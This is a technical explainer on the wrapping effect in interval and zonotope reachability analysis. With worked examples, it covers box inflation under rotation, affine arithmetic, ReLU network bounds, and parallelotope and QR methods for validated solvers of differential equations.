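# The wrapping effect in interval and zonotope arithmetic, and how to limit it in reachable-set bounds

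## Reachable sets and the shapes used to enclose them

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove that a controller keeps a robot or vehicle out of danger, to detect faults, and to predict what surrounding traffic might do. The exact set can rarely be computed, so programs compute a larger set of simple shape that is certain to contain it. Each computed set is the input to the next step, so the excess carries over and can grow exponentially, even where the true set shrinks. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Numerical analysts encountered it when interval methods appeared in the early 1960s, and Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, recalls that it gave those methods a bad reputation for work on dynamical systems.

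A discrete dynamical system is a rule xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) that maps the state at step k, a list of n numbers, to the state at the next step. The rule may change from step to step, and it may include a disturbance for which only the bounds are known. With a fixed time step Δt, a differential equation takes the same form, and f maps the state at one sampling time to the state at the next. For the linear equation dx/dt = Ax, f is multiplication by the matrix exponential of AΔt. If the system can start anywhere in a set X₀, its reachable set Rₖ contains exactly the states it can reach after k steps under any allowed disturbances.

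Simulation follows one trajectory at a time, so it cannot cover infinitely many starting points. Exact computation is not generally possible either. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) explains that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system ever reaches a given state. This holds even for some systems whose velocity is constant within each region of the state space. Most practical work therefore aims to compute an enclosure, also called an over-approximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set.

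### Soundness and tightness

A procedure F that takes a set and returns a set is sound for the rule f if F(E) contains f(x) for every set E and every x in E. If F is sound, E₀ contains X₀, and a program computes Eₖ = F(Eₖ₋₁), then every Eₖ contains Rₖ. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, also requires soundness when analysing neural networks, because a proof must cover every behaviour of the network.

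A sound enclosure may still be very loose. If it lies inside the set of safe states, so does the reachable set, and safety is proved. If part of it sticks out, that part may consist entirely of states the system never visits. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026) therefore stress in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* that a failed inclusion check is inconclusive. A counterexample would be an actual starting state and disturbance that together lead out of the safe set. The paper's algorithm uses the largest time step with which it can still prove safety. When the check fails, it goes back one step and tries again with a smaller time step, which gives a tighter enclosure.

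The tightness ratio is the size of the enclosure divided by the size of the true set, so a ratio of 1 means there is no excess. For a single number, size means the width of the interval, and *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) calls the ratio the overestimation factor. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) gives the excess as a percentage, so a ratio of 5 becomes 400%. In several dimensions, volume can be a misleading measure of size because a long, thin set can have almost no volume. Kühn uses a distance between the two sets for that reason. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) compares enclosures by adding up the half-widths of the smallest box around each one, which takes little computation.

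### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore formalized in the 1960s, replaces each number by an interval that contains it. Addition adds the endpoints, so [2, 4] + [−3, 2] = [−1, 6]. Multiplying by a negative number reverses their order, so −2 · [2, 4] = [−8, −4]. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints, so [−1, 1] · [−3, −2] = [−3, 3]. On a computer, the program also rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, since rounding errors could otherwise leave the true result outside the interval.

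Apart from rounding, each of these operations is exact when its operands vary independently. When a variable occurs more than once in an expression, the computed interval can be too wide, which is called the dependency problem. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent.

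Narrowing the input does not necessarily reduce the relative overestimation in interval arithmetic. Stolfi and de Figueiredo evaluate x(10 − x) on [3, 5] and get [15, 35], five times as wide as the exact range [21, 25]. On [3.9, 4.1] they get [23.01, 25.01], which is again five times too wide. Rewriting the formula sometimes works better. For x in [−1, 1], x² + x evaluates to [−1, 2], but the equivalent expression (x + ½)² − ¼ gives the exact range [−¼, 2] because x occurs only once.

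Intervals also lose relations between coordinates. The points (x, x) with x in [0, 1] form a diagonal line segment, but the tightest pair of intervals around it is the whole unit square. Neumaier treats wrapping as a special form of dependence that comes from long chains of nested operations. The two still need different remedies. Rewriting a formula can remove a repeated variable, but it cannot make a pair of intervals describe a slanted set.

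### Boxes, parallelotopes and zonotopes

A box, or interval vector, is a product of intervals, one for each coordinate, so its sides run parallel to the axes. The interval hull of a set is the smallest box that contains it. An invertible linear map followed by a shift turns a box into a parallelotope, which in the plane is a parallelogram whose sides need not run parallel to the axes.

The next shape uses the Minkowski sum A ⊕ B, which is the set of all sums a + b with a in A and b in B. This sum is the region that B covers when shifted by every vector in A.

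A zonotope consists of a centre c plus all sums β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, where each coefficient βᵢ ranges over [−1, 1]. The fixed vectors g₁, …, gₚ are its generators, and programs store them as the columns of a matrix G. The order of the zonotope is p/n, the number of generators divided by the dimension. (Kühn uses "order" for p itself.)

Kühn describes how to draw a zonotope by sweeping. If the centre is (0, 0) and the generators are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), moving a pen from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) draws a horizontal segment. Dragging that segment down by 1 and up by 1 sweeps out the square with corners (±1, ±1). Dragging the square along the diagonal, from a shift of (−1, −1) to a shift of (1, 1), sweeps out a hexagon with corners (2, 2), (0, 2), (−2, 0), (−2, −2), (0, −2) and (2, 0). Each generator contributes one pair of parallel sides, and the order is 3/2.

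A parallelotope is a zonotope with exactly n generators, all linearly independent, and a box is a parallelotope whose generators lie along the axes. Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, so a triangle is not a zonotope, and any zonotope that encloses a triangle also contains points outside it.

Three rules do most of the work in what follows:

- **Linear map.** A matrix M sends the zonotope with centre c and generators gᵢ to the zonotope with centre Mc and generators Mgᵢ. The result is exact.
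- **Minkowski sum.** Add the two centres and join the two lists of generators. This is exact too.
- **Interval hull.** The half-width in coordinate j is the sum of the absolute values in row j of G. The hull is the smallest possible box, though usually larger than the zonotope.

The third rule holds because each coefficient can be set to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its entry in row j, so no terms cancel. By the same argument, the largest value of a weighted sum ℓ·x over the zonotope is ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·gₚ| for any direction ℓ. Bjørn and colleagues use this formula to check safety limits without constructing the full set at every step.

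Linear maps and Minkowski sums matter most because a typical reachability program alternates between them. In the simplified loop that Krsmanović and colleagues give for nonlinear systems, the program approximates f near the current set Xₖ₋₁ with a linear map M, computes a set E that bounds the resulting error, and forms the next set as MXₖ₋₁ ⊕ E. Zonotopes are the smallest family of sets that includes all boxes and is closed under both operations. The table compares the common shapes. Its parallelotope row follows from the definitions, and the other rows draw on the survey by Althoff and colleagues.

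| Shape in n dimensions | Numbers to store | Linear map stays in the family | Minkowski sum stays in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2n | no | yes |
| Parallelotope | n(n + 1) | yes, if the map is invertible | no |
| Ellipsoid | n(n + 3)/2 | yes | no |
| Polytope given by m inequalities | m(n + 1) | yes | yes, at a cost exponential in n |
| Zonotope with p generators | n(p + 1) | yes | yes |

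The "no" in the first row is the source of the wrapping effect, since a program restricted to boxes must take a new hull after every map. The intersection, union and convex hull of two zonotopes are generally not zonotopes. The main advantage of zonotopes is that they need little storage. According to *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021), a zonotope with p generators in n dimensions has twice as many facets as there are ways to choose n − 1 of those generators. With 20 generators in 10 dimensions, it has 335,920 facets but can be stored as 210 numbers. However, every Minkowski sum adds generators, so a long computation needs order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators.

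### One step worked by hand

Suppose an object has position p between 1 and 3 and velocity v between 0 and 2. The starting set is a box with centre (2, 1) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one time step the position grows by v, the velocity halves, and a disturbance then changes the velocity by at most 0.2 either way. The matrix M for the linear part of this step has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.5).

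The linear map moves the centre to (3, 0.5) and the generators to (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). The disturbance is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and the single generator (0, 0.2), so the Minkowski sum appends that vector to the list. The new reachable set is exactly the zonotope with

centre (3, 0.5) and generators (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.2).

Its interval hull has half-widths 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the new position lies in [1, 5] and the new velocity in [−0.2, 1.2].

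Both intervals are as narrow as possible, yet the hull contains states that cannot occur. For example, the point (1, 1.2) cannot occur because the new position is 1 only if the object started at 1 with velocity 0, and its new velocity is then at most 0.2. After one step, the hull has area 5.6 and the zonotope has area 3.6, a tightness ratio of about 1.56.

Suppose the specification requires the velocity to stay below half the position, so that v − p/2 must be negative. On the zonotope, this quantity has centre 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the three generators contribute 0.5, 0 and 0.2 to its half-width. It therefore lies in [−1.7, −0.3], which proves the property. Interval arithmetic on the hull gives [−0.2, 1.2] − [0.5, 2.5] = [−2.7, 0.7], which does not prove the property because it includes positive values.

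### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic is the same calculation written one variable at a time. It represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The state after the step above becomes

p = 3 + ε₁ + ε₂ and v = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ + 0.2ε₃.

The coefficients of p form the first row of the generator matrix, and those of v form the second. The two coefficients of ε₂ form the generator (1, 0.5). The shared symbol ε₂ shows that p and v rise and fall together. Tracking shared symbols also makes x − x evaluate to exactly 0. For x in [0, 1], the form is 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, and both terms cancel when it is subtracted from itself.

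Nonlinear operations need an extra term. For x(10 − x) on [3, 5] again, x = 4 + ε₁ and 10 − x = 6 − ε₁, so the product is 24 + 2ε₁ − ε₁². Affine arithmetic keeps the linear part and replaces the last term, which lies in [−1, 1], with a new symbol ε₂. The resulting range is [21, 27], which is 1.5 times as wide as the true range, compared with 5 times for interval arithmetic. On [3.9, 4.1] the form is 24 + 0.2ε₁ + 0.01ε₂, and the ratio falls to 1.05 because the error term shrinks with the square of the input width. The replacement still loses some information, because later operations treat ε₂ as independent of ε₁ even though the term it replaced depends on ε₁.

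Rounding errors also get a new symbol. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that enlarging an existing coefficient instead would be unsafe, because it would falsify the relation to every other quantity that shares that coefficient's symbol. Converting back to intervals is always possible, but it discards all the relations between quantities.

### ReLU networks as a sequence of steps

Each layer of a neural network with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and replaces every negative component of the result with zero. This gives xₖ₊₁ = max(0, Wₖxₖ + bₖ), where the maximum is taken in each component and is usually omitted in the last layer. The network is a dynamical system with layers as time steps, except that the matrix differs from layer to layer, the number of coordinates may change, and the sequence ends at the output. If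 the starting set is all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.1 in each pixel, the reachable set is every output the network can give for them. Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, as Albarghouthi notes, so enclosures are attractive here too.

A box is easy to propagate through a layer. If x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3], a unit that computes 2x₁ + x₂ has the range [2, 5]. Since max(0, x) never decreases, applying it to the endpoints gives the exact range of a single ReLU. The range [2, 5] is unchanged, while [−1, 2] would become [0, 2]. Zonotopes pass through the linear part of a layer exactly, but the ReLU can bend the set, and enclosing the bent set takes an additional generator. Albarghouthi also rebuilds the x − x example as a small network, in which one unit computes −x and the next adds x. The output is 0 for every input, and zonotopes give exactly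 0, while intervals give [−1, 1] for inputs in [0, 1].

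## Why boxing the set at every step inflates it

If each step rotates the square with corners (±1, ±1) by 45 degrees about the origin, the first step moves its corners to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The smallest box around the rotated square has half-width √2 and twice the square's area. The extra area is four triangles that contain no reachable states, but a program that stores only the box must rotate them too. In the second step the box corner (√2, √2) moves to (0, 2), so the next box has half-width 2, although the true square has now turned 90 degrees and fits exactly into a box of half-width 1. Every further step multiplies the box's half-width by √2 again. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

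Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov work through the first step of this example in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (2005) and point out that the dependency problem plays no part in it. The new coordinates are multiples of x + y and y − x, so each variable occurs only once in each formula, and the whole excess comes from boxing a tilted square. If the steps come from a differential equation, every point added by the box starts another solution that the program has to enclose from then on.

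### Smaller steps make the box wider

For an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the box around the rotated square has half-width cos θ + sin θ. A full turn in N equal steps of θ = 2π/N therefore multiplies the box's width by (cos θ + sin θ)^N, although the true square returns to its starting position.

| Angle per step | Steps in a full turn | Growth per step | Growth over a full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
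| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 10° | 36 | 1.158 | about 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 1.017 | about 480 |

Steps of 90 degrees add no width because the rotated square is a box again. For small angles, cos θ + sin θ is close to 1 + θ, so a full turn of N steps widens the box by a factor close to (1 + 2π/N)^N, which tends to e^(2π), or about 535, as N grows. Smaller steps reduce the error of each step, but the final box converges to one about 535 times too wide, whereas ordinary numerical solvers become more accurate as the step shrinks. After a second turn, the box is roughly 287,000 times too wide.

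Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, recalls that researchers discovered and named the effect while using interval arithmetic to solve differential equations from given starting values. Moore encountered it in this setting and described it in a 1965 paper and again in the 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. Goldsztejn and Ishii (2016), in *A Parallelotope Method for Hybrid System Simulation*, reproduce the 1965 paper's drawing of a box after an eighth and a quarter of a turn, each time inside a larger upright box. Moore observed that only a few simple flows carry boxes to boxes, and proposed countering the effect with coordinates that move with the solution.

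The standard example from Moore's book is the pair of equations du₁/dt = u₂ and du₂/dt = −u₁, which rotates every point by one radian per unit of time. Neher and colleagues start it from u₁ in [0, 0.1] and u₂ in [1, 1.1]. After a full turn, the true set is the same small square, but boxing it at every very small step would give an interval of about [−26.7, 26.8] for u₁. Moore also ran an interval program on these equations from the exact starting point (0, 1), so all the uncertainty came from the computation. Between t = 3 and t = 9, the error bounds grew by a factor of 420, close to the small-step limit for boxing over six radians of rotation, which is e⁶, or about 403.

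### The law for linear steps

The same calculation works for any matrix. Let a box have a column vector w of half-widths, and let a step multiply the state by the matrix T. The box's generators lie along the axes, so T maps them to its own columns, scaled by the entries of w. By the rule for interval hulls, the new half-widths are the row sums of the absolute values of these scaled columns. They form the vector |T|w, where |T| is T with every entry replaced by its absolute value. T maps the centre of the box exactly, so only the half-widths need to be tracked.

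If a program applies T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and takes a new box after every step, the final half-widths are

|Tₙ| ⋯ |T₂| |T₁| w.

The interval hull of the true set has half-widths

|Tₙ ⋯ T₂T₁| w.

The first vector is at least as large as the second in every coordinate. Each entry of the product Tₙ ⋯ T₁ is a sum with one term for each path from a starting coordinate to a final coordinate through the intermediate ones. Terms of opposite sign cancel in this sum, but the formula for the first vector adds their absolute values, so nothing cancels. For linear steps, this lost cancellation accounts for the whole wrapping effect.

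Two successive rotations by 45 degrees illustrate this. Each has the matrix T with rows (c, −c) and (c, c), where c = 1/√2. The starting value of x affects the final value of x through both the intermediate x and the intermediate y. These contributions are c² = ½ and −c² = −½, which add up to 0 because the total rotation is 90 degrees. Boxing at every step uses their absolute values, which add up to 1. The other three entries of |T|² are also 1, so a square of half-width 1 ends up in a box of half-width 2.

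If disturbances and rounding errors at step k add an uncertainty with half-widths dₖ, the recursion becomes wₖ = |Tₖ|wₖ₋₁ + dₖ, and every later matrix |Tₖ₊₁|, |Tₖ₊₂|, … multiplies dₖ as well. The same recursion applies to the weight matrices of a neural network, except that the ReLUs between them can also change the widths.

Kühn states a version of the law for balls of any norm, where a ball is the set of all points within a distance r of a centre. The smallest ball around the image of such a ball under T has radius ‖T‖r, where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a vector. Repeating the step n times with a new ball each time gives the radius ‖T‖ⁿr, but the true set fits into a ball of radius ‖Tⁿ‖r. The repeated steps therefore overestimate the radius by a factor of ‖T‖ⁿ/‖Tⁿ‖. If distance is measured by the largest absolute coordinate, the balls are squares or cubes, and ‖T‖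 is the largest row sum of |T|. For the 45-degree rotation, this again gives a factor of √2 per step.

Kühn's version also shows that wrapping depends on the combination of shape and map. Rotation leaves a round disc unchanged, so discs would avoid the problem above completely. But they inflate under a shear that adds y to x and leaves y alone. This shear can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.618, so enclosing the result in a new disc at each of ten steps multiplies the radius by about 123. Without the new discs, the original disc sheared ten times reaches only 10.1 times as far as it did at the start. Boxes handle the same shear without any wrapping, because all entries of its matrix are non-negative and no terms can cancel.

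### Growing boxes in stable systems

Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and also scales it by 0.9, so all trajectories spiral into the origin. After 20 steps, the square has made two and a half turns and shrunk to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, of its original width. The half-width of the box, however, is multiplied by 0.9 · √2 ≈ 1.27 at each step, so the box is about 124 times as wide as at the start. The box would shrink only if the contraction factor were below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

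When every step uses the same matrix, the long-run growth factor per step is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues. In the example, this factor is 0.9 for the true set, whose growth depends on T, and 1.27 for the boxes, whose growth depends on |T|. The spectral radius of |T| is never smaller than that of T. Boxing in effect replaces the system with another linear system, which can be unstable even when the original is stable. Nedialkov and Jackson take this view of interval methods for differential equations in general. They treat reducing wrapping as a search for a more stable scheme, which lets them work with eigenvalues instead of complicated geometry.

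Neumaier uses the spectral radius to show that exact starting data do not prevent this inflation. If the first step leaves a rounding error of at least δ in every coordinate, the error bound at step t for the 45-degree rotation is at least δ times √2 to the power t − 1. With δ = 10⁻¹⁶, the bound exceeds 1 by step 108. The same analysis applies to systems that preserve volume, such as frictionless mechanical systems. For these systems, the determinant of T is 1 in absolute value and equals the product of the eigenvalues, so at least one eigenvalue has absolute value 1 or more. The spectral radius of |T| is therefore at least 1, and Neumaier notes that it is usually well above 1.

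Boxing can inflate the set even without rotation. One of Neumaier's examples has a matrix T with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so it stretches the plane in one direction and compresses it in another. Both rows of |T| sum to 10, so its spectral radius is 10. If the first coordinate starts with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁵, the half-widths of the true set are still below 3 · 10⁻¹⁰ after 16 steps, while those of the box are about 6. The system is unstable, so any valid enclosure has to grow, but one that only doubled at each step would have stayed usable for much longer.

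### The size of the starting set

Halving all the starting half-widths halves both |Tₙ| ⋯ |T₁|w and |Tₙ ⋯ T₁|w. For linear maps without disturbances, their ratio therefore does not depend on how large the starting set is. A square with a half-width of one millionth grows 16-fold over eight 45-degree rotations, just like a large one. (In nonlinear systems a smaller set does help with the part of the error that comes from curvature.)

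Splitting the starting set still helps somewhat, because each piece has a smaller absolute excess. Dividing each side of the original square into N equal parts gives N² small squares to propagate separately. After eight steps each piece has half-width 16/N and its centre is back in its original position, so together the pieces fill a square of half-width 1 + 15/N. Reducing the excess to 10% takes N = 150, or 22,500 pieces. After a second turn each piece has grown by a factor of 256, and the same accuracy takes N = 2,550, or about 6.5 million pieces. In d dimensions the number of pieces is Nᵈ, so splitting soon requires too much computation as d increases.

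### When boxes do not wrap

Boxes stay exact, meaning equal to the interval hull of the true set, whenever |Tₙ| ⋯ |T₁| equals |Tₙ ⋯ T₁|. This happens if all routes from any given starting coordinate to any given final coordinate contribute with the same sign. The simplest case is a sequence of matrices without negative entries. Rotations by 90 degrees and diagonal matrices also qualify, because each row and column has at most one nonzero entry. At most one route then connects any two coordinates, so no terms can cancel.

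The position and velocity example in the previous section belongs to the first case, since its matrix has no negative entries and the disturbance acts along an axis. Boxing the set after every step of that system always gives the narrowest possible interval for each coordinate, although it loses the relation between position and velocity. After two steps, for instance, both methods give half-widths of 2.7 for the position and 0.55 for the velocity.

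If a matrix has no negative entries, raising an input coordinate never lowers an output coordinate. Nonlinear maps with this property are called monotone, and boxes are exact for them as well. If the starting box has lower corner a and upper corner b, a monotone map f sends every state in the box to a state between f(a) and f(b). The system can reach both f(a) and f(b), so [f(a), f(b)] is the smallest box around the image. The same argument applies at the next step, starting from f(a) and f(b). Two ordinary simulations, one from a and one from b, therefore give the exact interval hull at every step, apart from rounding.

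### The wrapping function

For differential equations, the result of boxing at every step depends on the step size, which makes it hard to say how much wrapping a given equation causes. In *Wrapping Effect and Wrapping Function*, Anguelov and Markov (1998) remove this dependence by letting the step size go to zero. They prove that the enclosures from methods that repeatedly propagate a box and wrap the result then converge to a common limit, the wrapping function. An equation has no wrapping effect exactly when this function equals the tightest interval enclosure of the true solutions. In the thesis *Aspects of interval analysis applied to initial-value problems for ordinary differential equations*, Anguelov (1998) measures the effect by the difference between the two.

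For a linear equation dx/dt = Ax, the product law gives the limit directly. Over a very short time Δt, the step matrix is close to I + AΔt, where I is the identity matrix. Its diagonal entries are close to 1 and therefore positive, so taking absolute values does not change them. Every off-diagonal entry of A becomes its absolute value. As Δt tends to 0, the half-widths of the boxes come to obey

dw/dt = A\*w,

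where A\* has the same diagonal as A and the absolute values of A's other entries. For Moore's rotation, A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and A\* has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The half-width of a square then grows like eᵗ, which gives e^(2π) for a full turn.

If the system rotates at angular speed ω and all distances from the origin decay at rate a, the true set shrinks like e^(−at), while the half-width of the box changes like e^((ω−a)t). The boxes therefore grow whenever ω exceeds a, as in any lightly damped oscillator.

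Boxing at ever smaller steps can inflate the set far more than boxing once after a single long step. Neumaier's matrix with growth factors 2 and 10 comes from a differential equation near an unstable equilibrium. The equation's matrix A has rows (9.9, −7.6) and (12.6, −9.9), and one step covers about 0.46 units of time. The largest eigenvalue of A\* is about 13.9, so boxing at ever smaller steps multiplies the width by about 620 every 0.46 units in the long run, compared with 10 for a single step and 2 for the true set.

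Anguelov also shows that a differential equation is free of wrapping if some linear change of variables that maps boxes to boxes, such as reversing the sign of a coordinate, makes the right-hand side quasi-isotone. A right-hand side is quasi-isotone if raising one coordinate never lowers the rate of change of any other coordinate, though it may lower its own. Such an equation produces a monotone map over any length of time. Anguelov's thesis also gives the converse for linear problems. In two dimensions, the condition is easy to check, because reversing the sign of one coordinate reverses the signs of both off-diagonal entries of A, so it can make both non-negative unless they have opposite signs.

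Near an equilibrium, two species that compete for food each slow the other's growth, so both off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are negative. Reversing the sign of one variable makes both entries positive, and boxes then do not wrap. A predator and its prey affect each other with opposite signs, so one entry stays negative whichever variable is reversed, and the boxes still inflate.

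## Using parallelotopes that turn with the set

A rotated square is still a square, so a program that turns its coordinate axes along with the square can enclose it exactly. Most programs that compute guaranteed bounds for differential equations use some version of these moving coordinates, which go back to Moore. The enclosure is a parallelotope, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions of its sides after each step.

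### One recursion for every choice of directions

At step k, let the enclosure consist of a centre plus all vectors Bₖr, where Bₖ is an invertible matrix and r ranges over a box rₖ centred at the origin. The columns of Bₖ fix the directions of the sides, and the half-widths of rₖ scale their lengths. A linear step multiplies the state by T and adds a local error zₖ, which lies in a small box and covers rounding, truncation and disturbances. A deviation Bₖ₋₁r from the old centre becomes TBₖ₋₁r + zₖ. Multiplying this by Bₖ⁻¹ expresses it in the new coordinates:

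rₖ = (Bₖ⁻¹TBₖ₋₁)rₖ₋₁ + Bₖ⁻¹zₖ.

If wₖ and dₖ are the half-widths of rₖ and zₖ, the rule for interval hulls gives

wₖ = |Bₖ⁻¹TBₖ₋₁|wₖ₋₁ + |Bₖ⁻¹|dₖ.

The first term carries the old error and the second carries the new error, and a matrix Bₖ that works well for one may work badly for the other. If the user wants an interval for each coordinate, the program reports the interval hull, whose half-widths are the entries of |Bₖ|wₖ, but does not use it in the next step.

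Goldsztejn and Ishii prove that every invertible Bₖ gives a sound enclosure, even for nonlinear maps, so the choice of Bₖ affects only tightness. A program can therefore choose Bₖ with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and needs rigorous bounds only for its inverse. For a nonlinear map, T becomes a matrix of intervals that bound the map's derivatives over the current set, and the program must compute the matrix product Bₖ⁻¹TBₖ₋₁ before applying it to the box. If it multiplied Bₖ₋₁ by the box first, interval arithmetic would return an upright box, which would reintroduce the wrapping effect.

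In solvers for differential equations, each time step has two phases. The program first finds a rough box that contains every solution throughout the step, which also proves that the solutions exist. It then advances the solutions with a Taylor polynomial in time and uses the rough box to bound the omitted terms, which become part of zₖ. Zhang and Yap (2025) write in *A Novel Approach to Initial Value Problems* that all validated solvers appear to follow this pattern.

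For a linear system, the starting set can be kept out of the recursion. In *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016) track it separately as the image of the starting box under Tᵏ and start the recursion from r₀ = 0, so the recursion handles only the accumulated local errors.

### Following the set exactly

Moore's direct method takes Bₖ to be the identity matrix, which reduces the recursion to the law for boxes in the previous section. The method adds each local error to the old error, and a step takes about n² operations in n dimensions. It fails when the steps rotate the set.

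The parallelepiped method goes to the other extreme and takes Bₖ = TBₖ₋₁. Starting from the identity, this gives Bₖ = Tᵏ, and the recursion becomes

rₖ = rₖ₋₁ + T⁻ᵏzₖ.

The old error now passes through the step without inflation, whatever T is. For the 45-degree rotation with a starting half-width of 1 and local errors of half-width δ, the enclosure after eight steps has half-width 1 + 9.7δ. Boxing at every step gives a half-width of more than 16. Each step of the parallelotope method takes on the order of n³ operations, mostly for matrix products and a verified inverse.

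The weakness lies in the factor T⁻ᵏ. In the original coordinates, the newest local error contributes half-widths of |Tᵏ| |T⁻ᵏ|dₖ, although its true half-widths are only dₖ. If the eigenvalues of T differ in magnitude, Tᵏ scales like the k-th power of the largest and T⁻ᵏ like the k-th power of the reciprocal of the smallest. The contribution then grows like the k-th power of the ratio of the largest to the smallest, unless the eigenvectors lie along the axes. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.3, it triples at every step even though the system contracts in every direction.

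Repeated multiplication by T turns all the columns of Bₖ towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The parallelotope becomes very thin, so it must be made much longer to contain even a small upright box of local errors. The condition number of Bₖ, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector divided by the smallest, measures how thin it is. For the matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5 from the previous section, the condition number exceeds 10¹⁶ after about 24 steps, and double-precision arithmetic can then no longer distinguish the columns.

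Shear has the same effect, but more slowly. If every step adds y to x, the columns of Bₖ are (1, 0) and (k, 1), whose directions differ by only about 1/k radians. With equal local errors at every step and no initial error, the method's interval for x is exactly three times too wide, whereas plain boxes are exact for this map.

### Lohner's QR method

In his 1988 thesis, Rudolf Lohner kept the rotation but prevented the columns from closing up. His method factors TBₖ₋₁ into QₖUₖ, where the columns of Qₖ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and Uₖ has only zeros below its diagonal. (Textbooks write R for this triangular factor, hence the name QR.) It then takes Bₖ = Qₖ, and the recursion becomes

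rₖ = Uₖrₖ₋₁ + Qₖᵀzₖ.

The enclosure is always a rotated box. Its matrix has condition number 1 and an inverse equal to its transpose, apart from rounding. If T is a rotation, TBₖ₋₁ is already orthogonal, so Uₖ is the identity and the old error does not grow.

The factorization keeps the direction of the first column and removes from each later column its components along the earlier ones, so the order of the columns matters. Suppose a step produces a parallelogram with generators (10, 0) and (1, 1), whose area is 40. The enclosing rectangle has area 44 if it is aligned with the long generator and 240 if it is aligned with the short one. Lohner therefore sorts the columns by decreasing edge length before factoring.

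Neher and colleagues ran all three choices in Lohner's program AWA on three linear differential equations in three dimensions. Each coordinate started in the interval [0.999, 1.001], and the goal was to reach time 100.

| Directions Bₖ | Contraction (eigenvalues 0, −½, −¾) | Rotation (0, ±i) | Both (−½, ±i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | reached 100 | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| TBₖ₋₁ | stopped at 52.6 | reached 100 | stopped at 75.2 |
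| QR | reached 100 | reached 100 | reached 100 |

The entries in the second row agree with the explanation above. When the parallelepiped method stopped, the exact condition numbers of its matrices were about 10¹⁷ on the contraction problem and 2 · 10¹⁶ on the mixed one. Boxes succeeded on the contraction problem because it causes no wrapping. Reversing the sign of one coordinate makes all off-diagonal entries of the problem's matrix positive, which satisfies the criterion in the previous section.

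### Why the QR error grows at the natural rate

Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, use eigenvalues to explain why the QR method succeeds. They observe that the rule TQₖ₋₁ = QₖUₖ is simultaneous iteration, a standard algorithm for computing the eigenvalues of T.

Each step multiplies the first column of Qₖ by T and rescales it to length 1. Over many steps, the column turns towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue λ₁ is largest in magnitude, and the scale factor, which is the first diagonal entry of Uₖ, tends to |λ₁|. The second column is also multiplied by T, but the factorization removes its component along the first column at each step, so the second diagonal entry of Uₖ tends to |λ₂|. The remaining diagonal entries tend to the magnitudes of the remaining eigenvalues, in decreasing order.

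The half-widths of rₖ grow according to |Uₖ|. Because Uₖ is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and taking absolute values above the diagonal does not change them. The spectral radius of |Uₖ| therefore tends to |λ₁|, the spectral radius of T. Products of triangular matrices are also triangular, and their diagonals multiply entry by entry, so over many steps the entries above the diagonal can enlarge the bound but cannot change its exponential rate.

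Nedialkov and Jackson show that, for a constant matrix T whose eigenvalues are nonzero and all differ in magnitude, the error bound of the QR method is not much larger than that of the ordinary, non-interval Taylor method with the same order and step size. In the previous section's example with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, if the columns keep their original order, every Uₖ has the same pattern of signs. Nothing cancels, so QR gives practically the true half-widths, apart from new rounding errors.

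Eigenvalues of equal magnitude, which include the complex pairs of every oscillating system, are harder to analyse. If such a pair dominates, the first two columns of Qₖ keep turning, and the spectral radius of |Uₖ| is at least that of T in the long run. A larger value at each step need not mean overestimation, however. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (½, 0) has eigenvalues ±i and moves points around an ellipse in quarter turns. Starting from the identity and without sorting, QR produces triangular factors whose diagonals alternate between (½, 2) and (2, ½). Each factor has spectral radius 2, but two successive factors multiply to the identity, so the bound does not grow. In the examples that Nedialkov and Jackson tried, the QR error was usually not much larger than that of the ordinary method.

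### Blunting the sharp angles

A parallelotope fits a slanted set better than a rotated box does, so it would help to keep the parallelepiped method's directions while they stay well separated. Lohner mentioned this idea but did not implement it in his thesis. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino turned it into a practical algorithm, the blunting method.

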